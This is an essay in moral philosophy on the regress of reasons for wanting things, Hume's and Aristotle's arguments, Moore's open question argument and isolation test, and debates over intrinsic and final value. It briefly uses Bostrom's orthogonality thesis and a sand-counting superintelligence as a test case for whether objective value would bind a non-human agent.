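# Ends that are good in themselves: realist answers to the regress of reasons, and whether they would bind a superintelligence

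## Why reasons for wanting things must stop somewhere

In moral philosophy, a final end is something a person wants or pursues for its own sake, while a means is something a person wants because it helps bring about something else. On an ordinary day, people want most things as means. Shields (2014), in *Aristotle*, describes a man walking to a shop to get milk for his porridge. He wants the porridge because it is tasty and healthy, and he wants health because it is good for him. A friend who keeps asking why will at some point get no further answer. A person can also want the same thing in both ways at once. For example, she may care about her health for its own sake and also because she would lose her job if she became ill.

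If every end needs a further end to justify it, justifying any end starts a series called the regress of ends. Philosophers disagree about where it stops and whether anything justifies stopping there. Realist foundationalism is the view that the regress properly stops at ends whose worth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and that people can know this worth without further proof. Its best-known defenders are G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, who wrote in Britain in the first half of the twentieth century, and Derek Parfit, whose main work on the subject appeared in 2011.

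The question "why do you want that?" can be a request for an explanation of what led the person to want the thing, or for a justification, something that makes the thing worth wanting. Suppose a man goes back to the casino every night for the thrill of the bet. A psychologist who knew about the thrill might be able to explain fully why he goes back and still have no view on whether the thrill is worth what he loses. Philosophers therefore distinguish a motivating reason, which is the consideration an agent acts on, from a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of an attitude or act whether or not the agent notices it. An explanation can end in a fact about someone's psychology, but it is much less clear that a justification can, and several famous arguments about ultimate ends shift from one question to the other.

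### Aristotle on empty desire

The classic statement of the regress opens Book I, chapter 2 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle has just described how some pursuits serve others, as bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves generalship. He says the end of the higher pursuit is preferable because people pursue the lower end for its sake. He then supposes that we desire some end for itself and everything else for the sake of that end. Such an end would be the chief good. He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, because then the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

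Aristotle does not explain what "empty" means here, but a natural reading is that if the chain of reasons never ends, the agent never learns that anything is actually worth having. Suppose that bridles are worth having only because of riding, riding only because of victory, victory only because of something further, and so on without end. At each step he learns only that one thing would be worth having if the next were.

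Even if every chain of purposes ends somewhere, the chains need not all end in the same place. Shields points out that every archer aims at a target, but there is no single target at which all archers aim. Many commentators have accused Aristotle of inferring that all chains share one end from the claim that each chain has an end, although Green notes in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that they disagree about which of two sentences contains the mistake.

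Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, puts the point in symbols. Let *Pxy* mean that people pursue *x* because of *y*. A universal end, one because of which people pursue every end, exists if

∃x∀y *Pyx*.

A non-instrumental end, one that people pursue because of no other end, exists if

∃x∀y (*y* ≠ *x* → ¬*Pxy*).

Neither statement entails the other. If friendship and knowledge are both non-instrumental, people pursue neither because of the other, so neither is universal. If there were two universal ends, people would pursue each because of the other, so neither would be non-instrumental. But if both statements are true, exactly one end is both universal and non-instrumental, because every other end has the universal end as a further purpose and so can't be non-instrumental. Vranas thinks that Aristotle meant to combine the two statements, which would clear him of the famous fallacy.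 *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* defends him differently, arguing that he has in mind a single branching tree of purposes with one good at its top, and allows that there may be several trees.

The regress does not depend on who is right about Aristotle. Each justification has to stop somewhere, but different justifications could stop at dozens of places.

Vranas also finds a smaller gap that does matter. A chain that does not go on for ever may still have no last member, because it may be circular. People might pursue *a* because of *b*, *b* because of *c*, and *c* because of *a*. One reply on Aristotle's behalf is that he counted a circle as a kind of infinity. But then an end that people pursue because of itself would be a circle with one member, and so infinite too, and Aristotle clearly accepts such ends, including honour, pleasure and understanding. Anyone who wants to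 exclude circles therefore needs a separate argument from the one against endless chains.

### Hume on exercise, health and pain

The most quoted modern version is by David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He may also want health because he needs it for his work, want to work because he wants money, and want money because it buys pleasure. Hume thinks it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He concludes that one thing cannot always be the reason for desiring another, so something must be desirable on its own account, because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment".

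Francis Hutcheson argued in much the same way a generation earlier, in the *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* that he published with *The Nature and Conduct of the Passions* (1728). He separates "exciting" reasons, which are truths that move an agent to act, from "justifying" reasons, which are truths that win a spectator's approval. A lover of luxury can give an exciting reason for pursuing wealth, that it buys pleasure, but he can give none for wanting pleasure. He has an instinct towards happiness, but he is moved by the instinct and not by the thought that he has it, just as the stomach is strengthened by rhubarb and not by the proposition "rhubarb strengthens the stomach". Similarly, a generous man risks his life in a just war for his country, and serves his country because it is a valuable part of mankind, but he can give no exciting reason for caring about mankind. Hutcheson concludes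 that demanding exciting reasons for ultimate ends implies that there are no ultimate ends and that we desire one thing for another in an infinite series.

Hutcheson also saw that there are many such ends. People who want grapes, he remarks, do not want them as a contribution to the greatest possible sum of happiness, although philosophers who have formed the idea of such a sum tend to suppose that people want each pleasure for that reason.

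Hume's argument has two steps, and the second does not follow from the first. The first is that reasons of the form "because it leads to something else" must run out. Aristotle had already said this, and a realist can agree. The second is that sentiment alone, without the intellect, recommends the last thing in the chain. The man who hates pain cannot name a further end that hating it serves, but he may still be able to answer "because of what it feels like", which cites a feature of pain itself. Parfit later pressed this kind of reply against Hume's example.

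Hume has other grounds for his second step. He holds that reasoning discovers truths, including truths about means, and that approval is a feeling that follows once all the facts are known. Hume observes that Euclid explained every property of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because the beauty is an effect of the figure on a mind fitted to feel it. If the worth of ends is like that, ultimate ends do rest on sentiment. But then the conclusion depends mostly on the comparison with beauty, and the regress adds very little support. Hutcheson is clearer here. His regress concerns only exciting reasons, and to reach a similar conclusion about justification he has to add the premise that all justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense.

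Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), stresses that Hume gives reason a major part in working out moral principles, but on Hume's account reason cannot set the ends. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, illustrates the consequence with John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. If the man counts efficiently, Hume has no ground for calling him irrational. The only limit on ends that Piper can extract from Hume is that the object of desire must not contradict itself, as it does for someone who wants to be fashionably thin while eating Black Forest torte on demand. As she says, this requires only that an end be a possible end.

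### Four ways the series can go

A series of justifications that went on forever would require infinitely many purposes, which no human being seems to have. A deeper problem is that each link in the chain has the form "this is worth wanting if the next thing is". All of these conditional statements could be true even in a world where nothing is worth wanting, so the infinite chain by itself cannot settle whether anything in it is worth wanting.

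The chain of reasons may instead return to where it began, as when a man works to earn money, spends the money on staying healthy, and stays healthy so that he can work. The same defect appears on a smaller scale, since the three conditionals linking work, money and health can all be true even when all three things are worthless. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe, whom Vranas quotes, say that such a man could get everything he desires and still gain nothing that he really wants. A defender of circles can answer that worth belongs to the whole pattern, a life in which work, health and money fit together, and does not pass from one link to the next. That is a fair answer, and many people would find such a life good, but it makes the whole pattern the thing worth wanting, so the pattern looks more like a stopping place than an alternative to one. Vranas adds that people may also pursue one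 member of the circle for itself, in which case the circle is harmless but the justification comes from that member.

The series may also stop at a desire for which the agent has no further reason. Desire-based theories naturally stop here, because they hold that the agent's actual or informed desires provide all practical reasons. These theories assume little, since nobody doubts that desires exist, and they easily explain why an opera lover has a reason to buy a ticket when his brother, who is bored by opera, does not. But if wanting something is enough, counting blades of grass is as good a stopping point as relief from agony. Requiring the desire to be well informed may not help, because someone who wants to count blades of grass could know everything about grass.

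Finally, the series may stop at something worth wanting, whose worth explains why it is sensible to want it. This gives the justification a real end. But anyone who takes this option has to say what such worth is and how people can recognise it, and has to show that "it is simply good" is more than a refusal to continue the argument.

The regress counts against endless chains of reasons and against circles, but whether reasons end in bare desire or in real worth has to be decided on other grounds. The regress also cannot refute the view that all four options fail and that nobody has ever had a justification for wanting anything.

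### The same problem about knowledge

Beliefs raise a parallel problem. A belief seems to need a reason, the reason is usually another belief, and that belief needs a reason too. The reasons either go on for ever, go round in a circle, or stop at something with no support. Philosophers call these three bad options Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic. *The Regress Problem* describes two traditional solutions and a newer one. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without relying on other beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as parts of a system, and infinitists deny that an endless chain of reasons is as troublesome as it looks.

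Hume used both regresses, and *Hume's Infinite Regress Arguments* (2016) sets the two passages side by side. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume writes that when we infer an effect from a cause, we have to establish that the cause exists, and if we infer it from another cause, we have to establish that one too. We cannot carry on these inferences for ever, and only an impression of the memory or senses can stop them. Hume is therefore a foundationalist about both ends and causes, but the foundations differ. Seeing smoke can settle whether there is smoke, because sight puts the observer in touch with it. Hating pain ends the questions about exercise, but on Hume's view it does not put the man in touch with any badness that was there beforehand. A realist needs a stopping place that works more like the sight of smoke, and it is not obvious what would play the role of sight.

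In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Adrian Piper considers a person who judges her desires by further desires about which desires to have, and who can raise the same doubt again at every level. The person could stop because she is tired or unwilling to go on. But Piper argues that an authoritative stop needs a better ground than fatigue to differ from an arbitrary one, and so "we need criteria of rational final ends".

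Piper's target is the Humean picture of the self, but realists must meet her demand too. If one person stops at pleasure and another at his family's honour, both can call their end "good in itself", but that does not make either stopping point authoritative. Something about the end has to make a further "why?" out of place, whereas after an arbitrary stop the question still makes sense and has merely gone unanswered. Examples suggest that there is such a difference. Someone who knows what agony is like and asks why anyone should mind it appears to have missed something, but someone who knows what counting grass involves does not seem to have missed anything by asking why anyone should bother. A Humean will say that this contrast reflects only human feelings, and the examples alone cannot settle whether that is true.

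### What the realist claims, and a test case

Realist foundationalism combines three claims. First, there are final ends, which can justify the pursuit of other things and need no further end to justify them. Second, the worth of these ends does not depend on anyone's attitudes, though it may belong to something mental. Pain exists only in minds, but a realist can hold that it is bad while denying that its badness depends on anyone's opinion of it or wish to avoid it. Third, people can know of some such ends without deriving this knowledge from anything more basic. Moore expressed the view in terms of intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) glosses as the value that a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Parfit preferred to speak of features of a thing that give anyone a reason to want it.

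Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting them all. Hume agrees that there are ultimate ends but denies that their worth is independent of sentiment. A pessimist could accept that some ends are good whatever anyone feels, but doubt that human beings can tell which.

Every example so far has involved human beings, and because nearly all of them hate pain, it is hard to tell a discovery about pain from a fact about people. An agent with no human feelings would be a better test. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial agent far better than humans at reasoning and achieving goals in almost every domain, could be such an agent. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning,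 and the final goals he considers possible include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to a narrower version of Hume's separation of reason from morality. Realism and orthogonality could both be true, because the thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open whether counting sand is worth doing.

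Suppose agony is bad in itself and a superintelligence cares only about sand. Whether the badness of agony would bind the superintelligence depends on what "bind" means. It can mean that the superintelligence has a reason to prevent agony, that it would know of this reason, or that the reason would move it to act. The superintelligence might have the reason without ever learning of it, and it might learn of the reason and still do nothing to prevent agony.

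## What it means to be good in itself

A realist who says that agony is bad in itself has to explain what the words "in itself" add. G. E. Moore gave the most careful explanation, in works from 1903, 1912 and 1922. He argued that goodness has no definition, that nobody's attitude to a thing is enough to show that it is good, and that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing itself is like. Rejecting one of these claims does not require rejecting the others, and critics have weakened some more than others.

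### The open question argument

Moore (1903) argues in *Principia Ethica* that "good" cannot be defined, in the sense of listing the parts of which it consists. A horse can be defined by its legs, head, heart and liver and the way they fit together, but yellow has no such parts. A physicist can describe the light vibrations that correspond to yellow, but the vibrations are not what people see, and no description could make yellow known to someone who had never seen it. Moore thinks goodness is simple in the same way.

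His argument, in section 13 of the book, begins with three possibilities. "Good" may stand for something simple, for something complex that an analysis could take apart, or for nothing at all. He tries to eliminate the last two. Philosophers call this the open question argument, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Suppose that "good" means N, where N is some description such as "pleasant" or "what we desire to desire".
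2. Then the question "Is what is N good?" asks only whether what is N is N.
3. But anyone who thinks about the question can tell that it asks something more than that.
4. So "good" does not mean N.
5. The same goes for every other description that anyone proposes, so "good" does not stand for something complex.
6. Everyone understands the question "Is this good?", so "good" does stand for something.
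7. So "good" stands for something simple, which nobody can define.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Suppose a man believes that honour requires him to hate his neighbour, and he wishes that he wanted revenge more than he does. He already knows that he desires to desire revenge, but he can still wonder whether revenge is good, so these are different questions. Moore's own version is harder to follow. He asks whether it is good to desire to desire A, and remarks that nobody who asks this is thinking of anything as complicated as whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A.

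Moore calls the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property that good things have the "naturalistic fallacy". Oranges are yellow, but nobody infers that "orange" means "yellow". He also holds that goodness is non-natural, meaning roughly that it is not a property the sciences study. He does not argue for this separately in section 13, and just before that section he remarks that the fallacy would be the same even if goodness were a natural object.

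The argument leaves open which things are good. Moore says that Jeremy Bentham could be right that the greatest happiness is the proper end of action. Bentham's mistake, if he made it, was to support the principle with a definition of "right". Similarly, someone who ends the regress of ends at pleasure because "good" means "pleasant" has only defined a word and has given no reason for stopping there.

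In *Principia Ethica*, Moore held that "one ought to do this" means "this will produce the most good possible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts Bertrand Russell's objection that "we ought to do what will produce the most good" would then mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore soon gave up this definition of duty.

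Other critics attacked the argument itself. It tests one definition at a time, so a successful definition might still turn up, although this becomes harder to believe as the failures accumulate. William Frankena complained that step 3 begs the question, because anyone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. A correct analysis can also be surprising, because people may use a concept for years without being fully aware of what it contains. A question could then feel open when it is closed. Ross replied that the surprise normally wears off. Once we accept an analysis, we see that it only spells out what we already meant, but no amount of reflection makes "pleasure is good" look like that.

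The most damaging objection has been that two expressions can pick out the same property without competent speakers knowing it. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen. The question "Is water H₂O?" was open, yet the answer was yes. Similarly, goodness and pleasantness might be the same property even if the concepts differ.

Parfit replied that "water" means something like "whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers", which leaves a gap for chemistry to fill, whereas "good" leaves no such gap. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined two worlds in which different natural properties play the explanatory role that goodness is supposed to play. If "good" worked like "water", a speaker in one world who called something good would not contradict a speaker in the other who denied it, yet the two do seem to disagree. These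 are decent replies, but a determined naturalist can insist that goodness does have an explanatory role, or that the two speakers mean different things by "good". Moore's argument makes it hard to believe that anyone could settle by definition which ends are good, but it does not establish, as he wanted, that goodness is non-natural.

A realist about ends can accept that result. The composition of water does not depend on what anyone thinks of water, and if goodness turned out to be a natural property, it could be just as independent. A rival explanation of why the question stays open is a bigger threat to realism. Later philosophers influenced by Hume suggested that calling a thing good partly means committing oneself to pursuing it, and that describing a thing involves no such commitment. Many of them concluded that moral judgements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. The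 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a realist could accept the same explanation by holding that moral truths motivate people in a way other truths do not. The open question argument cannot show which of these views is right.

### Exact duplicates

Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, suspects that people who defend objective value usually want more than objectivity. They also want a thing's value to depend on what it is in itself. Suppose that "type A is better than type B" meant only that evolution tends to increase the numbers of type A and reduce those of type B. This definition would be objective, since it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. But people who think that goodness is objective would reject it as firmly as they reject the view that goodness is a matter of taste. By this definition, type B would have been better if a different climate or different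 laws of nature had led it to multiply instead, even though neither type had changed in itself.

What such people want, Moore says, is for value to be intrinsic. A kind of value is intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He draws two consequences. The same thing cannot have the value in one set of circumstances and lack it in another. And anything exactly like the thing must have the value to exactly the same degree. In symbols, let *N*(*x*, *w*) be the intrinsic nature of *x* in circumstances *w*, and *V*(*x*, *w*) its value there. For any *x* and *y*, and any circumstances *w* and *u*,

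if *N*(*x*, *w*) = *N*(*y*, *u*), then *V*(*x*, *w*) = *V*(*y*, *u*).

Two separate patches of colour can be exactly alike, but a loud sound and a soft sound of the same quality cannot. The rule does not determine how the value of a thing compares with the value of something slightly different.

When Moore says that exact duplicates "must" have the same value, he means that this would hold even in a universe with entirely different laws of nature. A patch exactly like a given yellow patch would be yellow in such a universe, and he thinks the same is true of goodness and beauty. A weaker rule, that no two duplicates ever actually differ in value, would be too easy to satisfy, because it may be that nothing valuable has a duplicate. Moore admits that he does not know what kind of necessity the stronger rule involves, since he cannot see how to derive it from any law of logic.

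He uses this rule to exclude subjective accounts of value. Suppose "this is beautiful" means that I have a certain feeling towards the thing. An exact copy might exist in a universe without me, and then it would not be beautiful. If the statement means that somebody has the feeling, the copy might exist where nobody does. If it means that anyone who saw the thing would have the feeling, the copy might exist under psychological laws that gave spectators a different one. The rule also excludes many objective properties, so being intrinsic is a stronger condition than being objective. For example, having a red ring around it is an objective property of a patch, since it doesn't depend on anyone's mind, but it is not intrinsic, because a patch without a ring may be exactly like it.

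There is an oddity in Moore's position, and he points it out himself. Goodness depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, but he denies that it is one of them. A complete description of a thing would have to mention that it was yellow or that it contained more pleasure than pain, but it could leave out that it was good. He finds it obvious that there is some difference in kind here and says that he cannot see what it is. (Some later philosophers hold that goodness only signals the presence of other features that give people reasons.)

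### Whose attitudes count

Moore (1912) gives the most direct statement of independence in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his book *Ethics*. He says that to call a thing intrinsically good is not to say that any being, "human or non-human", has any feeling, desire or thought about it. He concludes that proving some being has such an attitude is never enough to show that the thing is good.

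One of Moore's arguments in the book is about disagreement. If "this is good" only reported that the speaker approved of the thing, one person could call it good and another deny it, and both would be speaking the truth, so they would not be disagreeing. This works against the view that moral judgements report attitudes. It is weaker against the view that they express attitudes, because two people's attitudes can clash even if neither is true or false. When Moore met that second view late in life, in the work of C. L. Stevenson, he at first conceded that it had as good a claim to be right as his own. He soon went back to his old position and said he could not imagine why he had considered leaving it.

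Even if the argument shows that "good" does not mean "loved by some being", it does not establish Moore's conclusion that being loved is never enough to make a thing good. Similarly, "water" does not mean "H₂O", but it does not follow that a substance could be H₂O without being water. The rule about duplicates helps to support Moore's conclusion. If a thing's value depends only on its own nature, an onlooker's love cannot be what gives it value, because the same thing could exist without the onlooker.

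Together the two claims apply to every possible mind. If a superintelligence cares only about counting grains of sand, its caring does not make the counting good, and human boredom with sand does not make the counting worthless. An agony on another planet that is exactly like a human agony is just as bad, even if nobody on Earth ever hears of it and the machines there are indifferent to it. A very intelligent being's approval might be good evidence that something is valuable, but only to someone who already has grounds for trusting its judgement about value.

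Moore adds that every agent choosing between two sets of effects has a duty to prefer the better one. This is a further claim, and later critics have challenged it. Even if a thing's value is the same whoever considers it, it is not obvious that everyone who considers it has a reason to act.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argues that people conflate two distinctions when they contrast intrinsic with instrumental value, as they often do, and treat everything that is not a mere means as good in itself. One distinction is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from another source. She thinks goodness becomes too subjective if whatever people value as an end thereby counts as good in itself, and too objective, and rather mysterious,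 if it has nothing to do with anyone's interest, as Moore held. She prefers a view she finds in Kant, on which a person's happiness can be good as an end and still get its goodness from outside, from the fact that a rational person chooses it.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the need for distinctions and adds more. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it. A man who values his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither for its own sake nor as a tool. A miser loves money for its own sake although it has only instrumental value, and a child may love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although it has no value at all. These last two cases show that valuing a thing as an end does not make it good in itself, unless one accepts that the miser's money is good in itself.

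Langton's main objection to Korsgaard is that she makes the value of happiness depend on people choosing it. Langton's test case is Maria von Herbert, a reader of Kant who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. Maria told Kant that nothing attracted her any more and that she felt a vast emptiness inside and all around her. She valued nothing, including happiness. Langton argues that if happiness is good only because people choose it, then it has no value for Maria, yet surely it would be good for her to be happy. Korsgaard might answer that what counts is the choice of rational people in general, and that Maria's depression keeps her from choosing as they do. But the problem would return if everyone were as depressed as Maria, unless something about happiness itself made it rational to choose, in which case choice would no longer be the source of its value.

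Korsgaard's talk of a "source" of value is ambiguous in another way, which *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) illustrates with chess. The position of the pieces determines whether a move is legal, but only because people adopted certain rules. Similarly, one can ask which features of a thing make it valuable, and also what makes those features count. The features might all be internal to the thing even if our preferences are what make them count.

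This causes trouble for Moore. Suppose that actual human preferences give value to a certain kind of music because of how it sounds, and give it to every possible copy, including copies in universes without human beings. Duplicates would then never differ in value, so the value would pass Moore's test for being intrinsic even though it came from human preferences. Langton reaches a similar result from Korsgaard's later view that human beings confer value even on themselves. A person could do that if she were the only thing in existence, and an exact copy of her would do it too. Her value would be intrinsic but would still depend on her own attitude. Moore considered only what observers feel about a thing, and overlooked things that have feelings about themselves.

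Value can be intrinsic and still depend on attitudes, so a realist has to assert separately that it is independent of them.

### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

Other critics doubt that a thing worth valuing for its own sake must be good because of its internal features. Philosophers now often use the term "final value" for the value a thing has for its own sake, and leave open whether this value is also intrinsic. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, suggests final value may depend on a thing's relations to other things, and even on its usefulness. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan thinks the world may be better because it still exists. An atom-for-atom replica would have the same intrinsic value on Moore's definition, even though Lincoln never signed anything with it.

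Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers value it because it was hers, even if they have no use for it. John O'Neill's example is a wilderness untouched by humans, which people may value even if they can never visit it.

A follower of Moore can reply that the value belongs to a fact or state of affairs rather than to the pen or the dress. The state of affairs that a dress once worn by Diana exists contains Diana as well as the dress, so her connection with it is an internal feature of that state. Ross held that only facts can be good in the relevant sense. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this reverses the explanation, because if it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They add that it is hard to say which state is supposed to be good, since it might be that the dress exists,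 that it continues to exist, or that nobody deliberately destroys it. Reducing the value of things to the value of states appeals mainly to people who think that the only proper response to value is to prefer it or promote it, since what one promotes is always a state of affairs. But people also cherish, protect and admire things, and they can respond in these ways to the dress itself.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker gives a different reply, arguing that the examples fail by their inventors' own standards. On Kagan's account, the pen has final value because it was a useful means, and it was useful in the relevant sense because what it brought about was good. So the pen's value depends on the value of something else, which is what "for its own sake" was supposed to exclude. Similarly, Diana's dress would not have had the same value if she had been a villain, so its value depends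 on the value of her life. Tucker also accuses the critics of inferring that something is valuable from the fact that people value it. One person may love what another hates, but the same thing cannot be both finally good and finally bad. He thinks that the pen and the dress have sentimental value, which is real but exists only for the people whose feelings they stir.

Kagan could resist the first part of this by saying that the pen's usefulness gives it a value of its own, whatever the worth of the thing it was useful for, but that is hard to believe. If the pen had only been used to write shopping lists, it would have been just as useful for writing, and nobody would think the world was better for having it. A visitor from another planet with no feelings about Lincoln would be a better test than any human admirer. Many people who want to save the pen will hesitate to say that the visitor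 would be mistaken about its value if it burned and he did not care, and their hesitation supports Tucker.

The wilderness is a harder case because its value does not obviously depend on the value of anything else, and Tucker admits that it is unclear how his argument would apply to it. Anyone who shares O'Neill's judgement about the wilderness must either attribute its value to a state of affairs or accept that some final value is not intrinsic.

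Realist foundationalism is compatible with either answer. Suppose a forest is valuable because no human being has ever entered it. Its value then depends on a relation to human beings, but the fact that they have never entered it does not consist in anyone's attitude, so the value need not depend on what anyone wants or feels. A realist could therefore give up Moore's restriction to internal features and still hold that value is independent of attitudes, which is the claim that matters for an agent without human feelings.

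### Where the chain stops

These distinctions weaken an argument that once seemed an easy way to establish intrinsic value. The argument is that the regress of things that are good as means has to stop, so some things must be good in themselves. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this proves at most that final value exists. It doesn't show whether that value depends on a thing's own nature or on its relations.

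The argument also has to start from things that really are good as means. If it starts only from things people want as means, it proves even less. A miser's reasons for working overtime stop at money, which he wants for its own sake, but that does not make money worth having for its own sake.

A chain can also stop at something that is good for someone without being good in the sense Moore had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, whose health is good for him, and not only because of what it leads to. If John is a villain, one might deny that his health is a good thing, or even call it bad. When John explains that he exercises to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because it is good for him, he has given a reason that makes sense of his exercise. But his explanation doesn't settle whether anyone else has a reason to want him to be healthy.

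## Which ends are good in themselves

If Moore is right that goodness has no definition, we cannot use one to work out which things are good. We have to consider each candidate and ask directly whether it is good. Moore's account of intrinsic value suggests a way to do this. If a thing's value depends only on what the thing itself is like, its value would stay the same if everything else in the universe disappeared. So we can imagine the thing existing alone and ask whether it is good that it exists.

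### The isolation test

Moore sets out this method, which philosophers call the isolation test, in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*. In practice it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a candidate, such as pleasure, and separate it in thought from whatever usually comes with it.
2. Imagine a universe that contains this thing and nothing else, so that it has no effects and serves no purpose.
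3. Ask whether it is good that such a universe exists.
4. To compare two candidates, imagine each in a universe of its own and ask which universe is better.
5. Do the same for any larger whole to which the thing belongs, because the value of the whole may not match the value of its parts.

Moore thinks the test prevents two mistakes people tend to make. The first is supposing that whatever we cannot do without must be good in itself. Human beings cannot love or admire anything without oxygen, but a universe of pure oxygen would be worthless. The second is supposing that if one part of a valuable whole is worthless by itself, the other parts must hold all the value.

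His best-known use of the method comes earlier in the book, in the chapter *Hedonism*, where he argues with the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature if no human being could possibly contemplate it. Moore answers that he does think so. He asks the reader to imagine a world of mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, combined in the best proportions, and then a world that is one heap of filth. No human being has ever seen or ever could see either world. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful one should exist. He adds that if we could produce nothing better than beauty, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful. He admits that nobody will ever face such a choice, but Sidgwick had confined ultimate ends to human existence, so Moore needs only one counterexample.

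Moore's comparison doesn't fully exclude human reactions. He fills the ugly world with whatever is "most disgusting to us", so he chooses its contents by how people react to them. And a reader who imagines a sunset will probably imagine how it looks to someone standing in front of it. That puts back the spectator Moore told her to leave out, so she may only be preferring the view. Moore himself lost confidence in the result. By the last chapter he says unseen beauty has negligible value compared with being conscious of beauty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in *Ethics* (1912) he implicitly denied that unseen beauty has any value.

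Moore also applied the test to hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Sidgwick had considered other supposed goods apart from the consciousness that accompanies them, found nothing desirable left, and concluded that the value lay in pleasant consciousness. Moore objected that Sidgwick should also have considered pleasure by itself, by imagining someone conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even of being conscious. Moore believed nobody would think this very desirable, however much pleasure there was.

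A hedonist can answer that readers picture something like anaesthesia and fail to imagine the pleasure. But Moore has another comparison that doesn't require them to imagine bare pleasure. He describes a heaven that contains the greatest possible pleasure, all of it from the crudest sensual indulgence, with no affection and no contemplation of beauty. A hedonist has to say that nothing could be better, and some will, but most people will want to add something other than pleasure.

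### Wholes and parts

Moore's principle of organic unities holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values that its parts would have alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this in symbols. If two parts have the values *a* and *b* by themselves, and their combination has a further value *c*, the value of the whole is

*a* + *b* + *c*.

The extra term may be positive, negative or zero. Moore attached no numbers to it, so the following ones are only illustrative. Suppose that admiring a beautiful landscape is worth 10 whether or not the landscape exists, and that the landscape is worth 1 if nobody ever sees it. Suppose also that when someone admires a landscape that really exists, the combination adds 20. The whole is then worth

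10 + 1 + 20 = 31,

although the parts add up to only 11. A daydream of an equally beautiful landscape would be worth 10.

On Moore's view, the extra 20 belongs to the combination, and the landscape is still worth only 1. He has to hold this because a landscape's own nature does not change when someone looks at it. Other philosophers would let the landscape's own value rise from 1 to 21. The total is the same either way, but where the value lies can affect how we should feel about the parts. Moore held that vice and pain are both bad, but that punishing a wicked person can make a situation less bad. If vice counts for −10, pain for −5 and their combination for +8, the total is −7, which is better than the −10 of unpunished vice. The pain is still an evil and a reason for regret. If the pain itself became good, simple joy would be the right response to it. Someone who thinks that no one ever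 deserves to suffer will set the combination's value at zero and can still accept the principle.

The principle also exposes a gap in Sidgwick's argument. Suppose contemplating beauty without pleasure is worth 0, pleasure without an object is worth 1, and enjoying beauty is worth 20. Taking away the pleasure destroys all the value, as Sidgwick thought, but this does not show that the pleasure was worth 20.

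If, as Moore holds, combinations can add or remove any amount of value, isolating the parts reveals very little about how good it would be to have them together. We have to isolate the whole instead, but every whole smaller than the universe is part of a larger one, and Moore gives no rule for where to stop. The principle also makes his theory harder to refute, because whenever the value of the parts doesn't explain a judgement about the whole, he can attribute the difference to the combination.

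### Moore's answer: affection and beauty

Moore thinks the answer is almost a platitude once the question is clear. In *The Ideal* he concludes that the most valuable things we know of are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty in art or nature. He adds that no one can be justified in performing any duty, public or private, except for the sake of these things.

Both goods are organic unities. Enjoying something beautiful requires awareness of its beautiful qualities and an emotion that suits them. Moore asks what value the emotion aroused by Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have if the person feeling it heard none of the notes. A listener who heard every note but no melody or harmony would be missing something just as important.

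A true belief that the beautiful thing exists makes the whole much better still. To show this, Moore imagines a single person who spends eternity among beautiful scenery and admirable companions, none of which is real. He judges that a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and companions existed, partly because real companions would be good in themselves, but also because the person's belief is false. So although knowledge has little or no value alone, it can add a great deal to the value of other things.

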